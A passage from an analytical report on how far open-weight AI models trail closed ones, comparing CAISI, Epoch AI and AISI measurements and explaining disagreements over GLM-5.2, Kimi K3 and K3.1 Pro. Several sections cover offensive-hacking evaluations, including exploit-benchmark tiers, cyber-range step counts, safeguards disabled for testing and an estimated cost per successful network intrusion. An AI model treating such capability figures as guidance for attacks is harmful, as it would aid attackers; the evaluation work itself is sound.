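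V4 Pro is 51 points above GPT-5.4 mini. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin for the difference is √(28² + 46²), or 54 points, so the true gap could be from −3 to 105, and the two models could be equally able. The gap to Opus 4.6 is much clearer, at 199 ± 39. Independence is only an approximation, though, because CAISI estimated all the scores from the same tasks.

The 199-point gap between Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro corresponds to a difference of only 7.7 percentage points in their average scores on the nine benchmarks (70.7% and 63.1%, with CAISI's five domains weighted equally). Each percentage point therefore corresponds to about 26 points on the scale. The ratio is similar for V4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 mini (25) and GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.6 (21). This is probably because tasks differ so widely in difficulty that most are too easy or too hard to separate two neighbouring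 models, so even a modest difference in the average requires a large difference in ability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses the score on each whole benchmark rather than the result on each task. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* page, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

*σ*(*α*_b (*C*_m − *D*_b)),

where *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of nearly equal ability but saturates soon after. WeirdML and ARC-AGI-1 have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Moving from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI-1.

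The index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page. Epoch AI runs some of these tests itself and takes other scores from public leaderboards and developers' reports. It rescales each benchmark so that guessing scores zero and a perfect model scores 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%. Epoch AI also adjusts scores for known errors in the benchmarks. About 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 were faulty, so a raw score of 40% there would become about 70%.

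The scale has no natural unit either, because the formula includes slopes. As Ho and colleagues explain, the predictions stay the same if every slope doubles and every capability and difficulty halves. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that when the index began, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. At that rate, a model eight points behind would manage tasks about a third as long.

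The anchors have no error by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Checking whether two such intervals overlap is a common but poor way to judge whether the models are tied, even when the errors are independent. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the 90% intervals are 147.5 to 151.2 for V4 Pro and 150.5 to 153.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. These overlap, but the difference between the models is 2.5 ± 2.4 points, a range that excludes zero.

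The errors usually aren't independent, and this can matter far more. In Epoch AI's May 2026 figures, GPT-5.5's interval ran from 155.4 to 165.8 and overlapped with that of the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which ran from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had an interval from 146.4 to 157.6, even though the scale fixes its score at 150. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5 has no interval, and Kimi K2.6's has shrunk from 11 points to three and is no longer close to GPT-5.5's. The scores of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 had each moved by no more than 0.6 points. New benchmark results may account for part of the change, but most of the uncertainty in May seems to have been shared by all recent models. Such an error moves their scores up or down together and doesn't affect the gaps between them.

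Testers should therefore calculate the uncertainty of the difference directly. They can use the bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of the benchmark scores, refitting the whole index and recording the gap between the two models.

### Whether one number can describe a model

Both scales assume that a single ability explains a model's results on every test. V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, but it would have scored lower on all nine if it had a third of Opus 4.6's odds on every task. The 24% figure is therefore an average that will be too low for science questions and may be too high for hacking tasks.

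Ho and colleagues checked this assumption by comparing predicted scores with actual ones. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, ability, difficulty and slope together explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimize for different skills.

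*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes a framework that rates models on 18 separate scales instead of one. This gives more detail about a model's abilities, but the model can then lag the frontier by a different number of months on each scale. CAISI and Epoch AI publish both a general scale and separate scales for particular domains, including hacking.

### Whether a task is equally hard for every model

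The formulas also give each task or benchmark one difficulty for all models, but a different harness or token budget can make the same task harder for one model than another. CAISI limits this problem by controlling both. Epoch AI can control them only in the tests it runs itself, and many outside scores come from different set-ups. Epoch AI also takes each model's best result across the settings and providers tested, which gives a model with many results more chances of a lucky high score.

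Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are particularly uncertain. If every model scores near zero on a test, the scores can't show whether it is hard or extremely hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason.

ECI scores also change when new results are added, because each score depends on all the others. Between May and September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 156.6 to 154.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 to 161.7. The gap between them grew from 2.8 points to 7.1, although neither model had changed. Published ECI scores are therefore best compared within the same version of the index.

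### Weights and missing results

CAISI's choice to weight its five domains equally greatly affects V4 Pro's score. If each of the nine benchmarks counted equally instead, the maths contests would make up a third of the total, and V4 Pro would trail Opus 4.6 by an average of 4.8 percentage points rather than 7.7. At 26 scale points per percentage point, the gap would be about 125 scale points rather than 199.

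The effect on the lag would be smaller. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about level with GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 was 460 points higher in April 2026. Closed models had gained about 54 points a month, so the extra 75 points would bring V4 Pro closer to the frontier by less than a month and a half. Neither set of weights is correct in itself, since a company that needs mathematics and a government worried about hacking could reasonably choose different ones.

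Epoch AI's index gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most information about overall ability, rather than assigning weights by domain. The mix of domains therefore depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI collects and how steeply scores on them rise with ability.

Item response models skip missing results. This does no harm if the results are missing for reasons unrelated to how well the model would have scored. GPT-5.4 mini, for instance, has no ARC-AGI-2 score because of technical problems with the run. But the formula can't account for a weakness that shows up only on the missing test. If V4 Pro had missed ARC-AGI-2, its average deficit to Opus 4.6 would have been 5.3 percentage points instead of 7.7, and its scale score roughly 60 points higher. GPT-5.4 mini's missing result could easily change its score by more than the 51 points that separate it from V4 Pro.

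Estimating a missing score doesn't solve this. CAISI's 32% estimate for V4 Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond assumes that the model would do as well on the challenges it didn't attempt as its estimated ability predicts, so the estimate can't show whether the model is unusually strong or weak on them.

Gaps in benchmark data are most misleading when developers publish only their good results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report a model's score whether it is good or bad.

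### What contamination does to the fit

In an item response model, a leaked answer counts as a sign of ability. Suppose an open-weight model can solve 50 of 100 equally hard tasks on its own and ten more with leaked answers. The leak raises its odds of solving a task from 1 to 1.5, which adds 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points, on CAISI's scale. If the model also took nine uncontaminated tests of the same size and difficulty, the leak would add only about seven points overall.

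On Epoch AI's scale, the effect of leaks depends on the slope, *α*. Near the middle of a benchmark's score range, one ECI point changes the score by *α*/4, which is two percentage points when the slope is 0.08 and about five when it is 0.21. If leaks raised a model's scores by eight percentage points on every test, its ECI would be about four points too high with the shallow slope and one and a half too high with the steep one. At the recent pace of closed models, this would make the model's lag look between one and three and a half months shorter than it is.

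Leaks can also lower the scores of clean models. If most models in the data have seen a test, its estimated difficulty falls. A model that hasn't seen the test then gets less credit for the tasks it solves and a larger penalty for those it fails. In the example with 100 tasks, if the leak had raised every other model's odds by half, the test would look 70 points easier than it is, and the clean model's result would look 70 points too low.

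A contaminated model may score above its predicted level on public tests and below it on private ones. But an uncontaminated model that is good at the subjects of the public tests would show the same pattern. Epoch AI says its index may understate the gap between open-weight and closed models, because there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize harder for benchmarks. The longer lags Ihle found on private benchmarks are consistent with that.

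### Turning scores into months

The lag is usually defined as the time from an open-weight model's release back to the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. It depends only on the release dates and the order of the scores, so stretching the score scale doesn't change it.

Another method replaces the individual closed models with a trend line. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the closed models that set new records from September 2024 to June 2026 and found a rise of 14 ECI points a year. Testers can read off the date on which the line reached the open-weight model's score. Applied to Epoch AI's September data, the two methods give these lags at release:

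| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag to that model | Lag to the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 months | 2.2 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 months | 6.3 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months | 7.6 months |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 | 8.5 months | 9.2 months |

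When the lag is measured against individual closed models, a small difference in score can change it by months. Kimi K2.6 scores less than two points above V4 Pro, but its lag behind the first closed model to reach its score is three and a half months shorter. This is because Gemini 3 Pro raised the closed record from 150.3 to 153.1 when Google released it in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 scores just above 150.3, so its lag is counted from Gemini 3 Pro's release. A trend line smooths out such steps and puts the two open models only about a month and a half apart. But it assumes steady progress, and its slope may depend on the start date the tester chooses.

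Epoch AI's estimate that V4 Pro lagged the frontier by 8.5 months is close to CAISI's estimate of eight, although Epoch AI uses a much larger set of benchmarks. This agreement makes it less likely that CAISI's choice of tests was unfair to V4 Pro, but the two estimates aren't fully independent because they share several benchmarks. V4 Pro's lag also overstates how far behind open-weight models were as a group, because V4 Pro wasn't the best open-weight model of its month on Epoch AI's scale.

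CAISI also draws trend lines, but for American and Chinese models. It includes each country's record-setting models since OpenAI's o1 and reports that the American line tends to lead by about eight months. This matches the gap between closed and open-weight models only while the best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese.

### Looking forward from a closed model

A defender who has just seen a dangerous closed model wants to know how long an open-weight model will take to reach the same level. The forward lag measures this by starting from the closed model's release, and it can differ a lot from the backward lag. GLM-5.1, from Z.ai, was the first open-weight model to reach GPT-5's score, in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release. The backward lag for GLM-5.1 is only 4.6 months, because the first closed model to score at least as high was Gemini 3 Pro,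 released 4.6 months before it.

Both figures are correct because the two lags start at different dates. The forward lag runs from GPT-5's release until an open-weight model reached its level, which GLM-5.1 did with a score of 150.9, slightly higher than GPT-5's. The backward lag starts later, when a closed model passed GLM-5.1's level. A government that used the backward lag to plan its defences would have expected about three months less time after GPT-5 than it actually had.

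Forward lags are harder to average, because the lag is still unknown for any closed model that no open-weight model has matched. At the end of May 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had been out for more than six months without an open-weight equal. Leaving out such cases drops some of the longest waits and makes the average too short. Statistical methods for unfinished waiting times, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, can correct for this.

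### Why Epoch AI's eight points became four months

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been an average of eight ECI points and four months behind the frontier since January. At a rate of 14 points a year, gaining eight points should take almost seven months.

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch AI counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it refitted the index on many random samples of the scores. If the open-weight model scored higher than a closed model in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI treated it as having plausibly caught up.

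Kimi K2.6 illustrates the effect. Its September score of 151.0 is two points below Gemini 3 Pro's, so it had not caught up on the scores alone. But if the errors were independent, it would score higher in about 8% of samples, which is enough to count as catching up under Epoch AI's rule. Gemini 3 Pro held the record until 10 December 2025, so Kimi K2.6's lag at release would be 4.3 months instead of 5.0.

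When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The remaining discrepancy is small enough that uncertainty and uneven progress could explain it. The 90% interval for the average gap is 7 to 11 points, or six to nine months at 14 points a year. Closed models also gained almost seven points between mid-December and late April, faster than the long-run trend, and faster progress shortens the time needed to cover an eight-point gap.

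The four-month figure is best read as the shortest average lag consistent with the data. Noisier data would shorten it, because more closed models would fall within the range of uncertainty. Someone who wants evidence of a match could instead require the open-weight model to come out ahead in 95% of samples, which would give a lag of six months or more. The best estimate of the lag is six months.

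### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's first estimate on this scale, in October 2025, was three months and about seven points, averaged over the period since January 2023. Later estimates cover different periods and skills:

| Published | Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro's general ability | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, daily average since January | 4 months (6 by score alone) |
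| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability on 3 December | 93 days |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's index for hacking, the Cyber ECI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the top open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The general index contains almost no hacking tests, so Epoch AI added 34 and refitted the difficulties, as its *Domain-specific ECI* page explains. It then estimated each model's ability from the hacking results alone. The method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the scores can't show whether hacking ability is growing faster than other skills. Measuring a backward lag only requires knowing which closed models GLM-5.3 matches, which the scores can still show.

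Raschka's figure uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis. The company's *AI Trends* page describes the index as another item response estimate, but it draws on the company's own set of tests. Such differences can change the measured lag considerably. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at release, whereas on Epoch AI's scale it was 34 days behind o1.

Estimates of V4 Pro's lag vary even more. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's older Intelligence Index, which puts V4 Pro level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a lag of only 2.2 months. Epoch AI's scale puts Sonnet 4.6 three points ahead of V4 Pro. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* treats the Intelligence Index as crude and prefers Epoch AI's scale because it uses item response theory. But the theory's one-parameter formula ranks models that took the same tests exactly as a weighted average would.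 The mix of tests probably explains more of the disagreement about V4 Pro than the statistical method does.

### Why the lag grows every day

Raschka gives two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind closed models. When Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November, it scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December, 29 days later, no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. Measured this way, the lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears, and then it drops.

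The average gap over all days is therefore longer than the average over release days. If each new open-weight leader is *L* months behind at release and a new one arrives every *T* months, the daily average is *L* + *T*/2. For example, a lag of two months at release and three months between releases gives a daily average of three and a half months. Epoch AI's general estimate is a daily average, while CAISI measured V4 Pro shortly after its release, so the wait between releases can't explain why CAISI's figure is longer.

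The lag in months also grows if closed models stop improving, even though the gap in ability stays the same. Conversely, a sudden leap by a closed model can widen the gap in ability immediately while barely changing the lag. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI of 174 in November 2026, about six points above the trend line for earlier reasoning models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's backward lag still runs from the date Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's level, so it grew by just one day, as it does on any other day.

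## Why evaluators disagreed about GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Six assessments of GLM-5.2 from June and July 2026 put it about three to seven months behind closed models. None put it level with the frontier at the time. Z.ai, its developer, placed its coding "between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" in an announcement that CAISI quotes. Three of the other assessments concern hacking and two concern general ability. One of the general assessments is from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index as it stood on 17 June, the day after GLM-5.2's release.

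| Evaluator | Domain | Tests | Settings | Comparable closed model | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding | "Standard coding benchmarks" | Similar token use for each model | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Under 4 months |
| CAISI | General | 15 benchmarks in maths, science, software and hacking | Eight-bit copy on CAISI's servers, maximum reasoning | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
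| CAISI | Hacking | ExploitBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and two older tests | Same copy; 300 messages per ExploitBench task | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | 70 tasks | Five attempts, 2.5 million tokens each | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated networks | "The Last Ones" and other ranges | On "The Last Ones", ten attempts, 100 million tokens each | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
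| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General | Intelligence Index, which includes GPQA and Terminal-Bench | Those of Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |

### Z.ai's coding claim

The choice of domain explains part of this spread, but it can't explain Z.ai's claim, because CAISI also tested coding. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 19 on PortBench. Based on CAISI's previous evaluation, it also trailed Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named, by about 4 and 18 points respectively.

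In response to Z.ai's claim, CAISI points out that PortBench is uncontaminated. This suggests that GLM-5.2 did better on the standard benchmarks because it had seen the questions or trained on similar ones. That may explain part of the disagreement, but GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public.

Z.ai also limited its claim to "similar token consumption". CAISI gave both models the same maximum budget, but a model can stop well before reaching it. If Z.ai held actual token use equal, it may have compared GLM-5.2 with an Opus model running at reduced effort. Z.ai's harness could also have affected the result. CAISI's comparison is more relevant than Z.ai's to a buyer who can turn up the effort on Opus 4.8.

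Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 score within a point of each other on PortBench, so the benchmark can't place a model between two neighbouring versions of Opus. It can only show that GLM-5.2 was well behind both versions CAISI tested.

### Agreement on short hacking tasks

CAISI reached two different verdicts because it fitted one scale to all 15 benchmarks and another to the hacking tests alone. PortBench, GLM-5.2's weakest software result, counts only towards the general scale. The 15 benchmarks don't include ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on which DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points. If GLM-5.2 is also weak at such puzzles, it would have looked further behind on CAISI's previous suite, which included them. Z.ai's maths prompt also helped GLM-5.2.

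The best-supported conclusion is that GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. CAISI and AISI both reached it, using different tasks and token limits. CAISI hosted the model itself, while AISI used a provider other than Z.ai. The agencies could still have made the same mistake, because neither tuned its harness to GLM-5.2. Readers can't check CAISI's comparison in detail, because Opus 4.6 appears on its chart of hacking ability but not in its table of scores.

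The longer lag AISI found on simulated networks reflects the length of the task. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of "The Last Ones" with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and stalled only after step 11, so its difficulty was with the later stages of the attack. The seven-month figure is the better one for a defender worried about someone breaking into a whole network, even though it comes from fewer tests.

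The two verdicts on general ability are harder to reconcile. The mix of subjects probably matters more than contamination. The closed models in the two comparisons, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, are only about three months apart, and a change in the mix could easily move GLM-5.2 from one to the other. Open-weight models do tend to look closer to the frontier on public tests, but CAISI's result also rests mostly on public tests. PortBench is the only one of its nine current capability benchmarks that isn't public.

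The 3.4-month figure also doesn't measure how much better the best closed model was, as *How far behind is open-source AI?* itself cautions. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so its later estimate of 4 to 7 months looks like progress. But thezvi argues that the gap in ability is about as large as before because closed models now improve faster.

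### Kimi K3's high rankings

Evaluators seemed to disagree more sharply about Kimi K3. Moonshot AI introduced it on 16 July 2026, and thezvi collected the early results. K3 ranked first for front-end code on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It came second on a debating benchmark and third on the overall index that thezvi trusts most. Based on the Arena ranking, the news site Axios declared that China had erased America's lead.

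A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 was "significantly below" the best closed models at hacking. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the top American models reached step 28.5.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a ranking doesn't measure how far a model is behind the leaders. On a preliminary, unofficial estimate of Epoch AI's index, K3 fell between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. thezvi takes that to mean that Moonshot, K3's developer, is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic but ahead of Google, Meta and SpaceX. Moonshot could therefore be third and still be about six months behind the top two.

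K3's result on "The Last Ones" puts it just above Opus 4.6, as the general estimate did. K3 reached 17 steps on this range, while Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 and Mythos Preview, from April, had averaged 22. The gap between K3 and the top American models looks large because those models had improved so much since April and the test was hard enough to show the improvement.

By that comparison, K3 came out about five months after the closed model it most resembled on the range. Raschka puts it only 95 days behind in general ability, counting from 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights. So K3, like GLM-5.2, has a shorter lag on Artificial Analysis's measures than on most others.

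K3's average of 17 steps includes the one run in ten that completed the attack, and the other nine averaged about 15. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 17 has therefore done less than half of the work, and the 11.5-step gap between K3 and the top models understates the difference.

### What an ExploitBench score means

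Each of ExploitBench's 41 tasks uses a real flaw in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a version of V8 with the flaw and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark awards up to 16 flags per task, in five tiers. A model that got every flag up to a given tier, on every task, would have the score in the last column:

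| Tier | Flags | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty part of the code | 2 | 12.5% |
| Triggers the flaw, for example by causing a crash | 3 | 31.3% |
| Reads or changes memory within a confined area | 4 | 56.3% |
| Reads or changes memory outside that area | 5 | 87.5% |
| Takes control of the program | 2 | 100% |

K3's 32% is close to what a model would score by triggering every flaw and going no further. Because the benchmark grades each flag separately, K3 may also have reached that score by going further on some tasks and failing to trigger the flaw on others. Either way, much of its score could come from steps that don't yet give an attacker any control.

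A score of 32% against 76% therefore doesn't mean that K3 is 42% as useful to an attacker. The number of tasks on which the model ran code of its choice (none for K3, 20 on average for the top models) is more relevant to someone who needs a complete exploit for one of these flaws. The partial score is better for a defender who wants early warning of progress, because it shows a difference between K3 and GLM-5.2 (24% in the same assessment) when a pass-or-fail test might give both models zero.

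The joint assessment was preliminary and used only these two tests, but the security company Irregular later found much the same ranking. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that a self-hosted copy of K3 was the first open-weight model the company had tested to solve a challenge on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none. Neither model solved anything on FrontierCyber, which requires new research on real targets.

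Closed models first solved CyScenarioBench challenges in early 2026, roughly half a year before K3 did. Irregular thinks K3's remaining weakness is more a failure to keep long operations on track than a lack of security knowledge. GLM-5.2's stall on "The Last Ones" may have the same cause.

### Distillation as a possible explanation

The Decoder suggests that K3 is weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it on Claude's output. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so training data drawn from Claude's replies would contain few good examples of hacking. K3 could then match Claude on ordinary benchmarks without learning to write powerful exploits. The Decoder cites the joint assessment as support, in which the testers turned off the closed models' outer safeguards and so measured abilities that the public can rarely access.

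The results fit that account, but they would look the same if K3 were behind at hacking for any other reason. Neither test examined K3's training data. One person whom thezvi quotes raised the same idea, but thought it more likely that open-weight models still have a long way to go in reasoning.

Under the theory, GLM-5.2 should be further behind at hacking than in general if Z.ai also trained on Claude's output, but CAISI found the opposite. K3's hacking ability may also not lag its general ability by much, since K3 scores just above Opus 4.6 on both Epoch AI's general index and the hacking test "The Last Ones". Any gap could also exist because K3 had little practice with security tasks. Moonshot later attributed part of K3.1 Pro's improvement at hacking to such practice.

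Evaluators could test the distillation theory by giving K3 pairs of tasks that need the same skills, where Claude's filters would block one task and allow the other. If distillation is the cause, K3 should do much worse on the blocked tasks, whereas a general weakness in reasoning would lower its scores on both.

### Why GLM-5.2 has two ExploitBench scores

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one. NIST released the two reports six days apart. The benchmark has 656 flags (41 × 16), so the scores differ by about 17 flags (about 140 versus 157).

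Chance could account for the 2.6-point change. Suppose the number of flags GLM-5.2 gets on a task typically varies by two from one run to the next. With three runs of all 41 tasks, this variation alone would give the average score a standard error of about 1.1 points. The difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a change of 2.6 would be unremarkable. CAISI's published error of 0.9 points, which is probably too small, makes the change look more surprising than it is.

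The set-up may also have changed. For its own assessment, CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect, AISI's testing software, and adjusted its agent to resemble the official one. It also turned on AutoNudge, a feature that presumably prompts a model to continue if it stops too early. The joint assessment doesn't describe its harness, message limit or number of runs. A higher message limit would probably raise the score, as would counting each task's best run instead of the average.

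The other models' scores don't settle which explanation is right. Mythos Preview had the highest score in CAISI's assessment, 57.2%, while the top models in the joint assessment averaged 76.2%. If Mythos Preview were one of those top models, a gap that large would suggest a different set-up. But the joint assessment doesn't name them and describes them as the most recent, so they may just be better models.

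Until the agencies explain the difference, readers should compare only scores from the same assessment. K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 8 points in the joint assessment. Using CAISI's earlier score for GLM-5.2 instead would give a lead of almost 11 points, which overstates it by a third. GLM-5.2 is behind Opus 4.8 on either score.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

By December 2026, an open-weight model had matched a much stronger closed model at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two on three new ranges with better security than "The Last Ones". K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which came out in June, even though Moonshot had filtered security material out of K3.1 Pro's training data.

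Faisal reports the detailed results, and AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the same counts for the first range:

| Range | Conditions | K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside the network; antivirus on every machine; 23 steps | 3 of 10 attempts, average step 20 | 2 of 10 attempts, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside with no password; patched machines and one vulnerable website | 1 of 10 attempts | No successes; best run reached step 21 |
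| Zero Energy | No planted route and no known weakness | 0 of 12 attempts | 0 of 12 attempts |

Both models used the same agent and the same hacking tools, without internet access. K3.1 Pro, tested as released, refused nothing.

"Comparably" can mean that both models are able to do something, or that they do it equally often. The Doing Life results establish that both models can complete the attack, because one success by each is enough to show this. They are much weaker evidence that the models succeed equally often. If Mythos 5's true success rate were 40% and K3.1 Pro's were 20%, K3.1 Pro would still do at least as well about 22% of the time when each made ten attempts. According to Faisal, AISI accepts that it can't rule out modest differences.

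If both models truly succeed a quarter of the time, it would take about 80 attempts with each to show that their success rates are within 20 percentage points of each other. A successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, 80 attempts with it would cost about $3,400, which a government could afford. At that price per run, an attacker would pay about $140 per success on Doing Life, because seven of the ten attempts failed.

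The average steps suggest a closer match than the success counts do, because they use information from every run. But if both models tend to get stuck at the same difficult step, their averages will be close even when one gets past it more often. The tie on Zero Energy adds almost nothing to the comparison, because both models failed every time.

AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held at four to seven months. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), about four and a half months after Mythos 5. The weights became publicly available on 4 November, which would make the lag almost five months. It would be longer if a closed model from before June did equally well on these ranges.

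### Why this was not parity with the December frontier

AISI chose Mythos 5 to represent the closed frontier of June, but it was no longer even Anthropic's most capable model. The best closed models of December could break into the Zero Energy network, which neither Mythos 5 nor K3.1 Pro managed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models did so in every run they completed, with their safeguards disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models when K3 came out, failed every time.

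Twelve failures in a row don't prove that K3.1 Pro could never succeed on Zero Energy, since a model with a 20% chance per attempt would fail all twelve about 7% of the time. But a model level with GPT-6 Astra would hardly ever fail all twelve. Zero Energy also tests a different kind of attack, because it lacks the kind of routes that designers planted in the two Doing Life ranges.

K3.1 Pro was behind in general ability too. Raschka gives its score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index as 337 on 3 December, and Claude Fable 5.2's as 368.

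None of these ranges has defenders who respond to an attack. AISI also did not test the two models on writing exploits, where K3 had been weakest. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of December's leading closed models during 2027.
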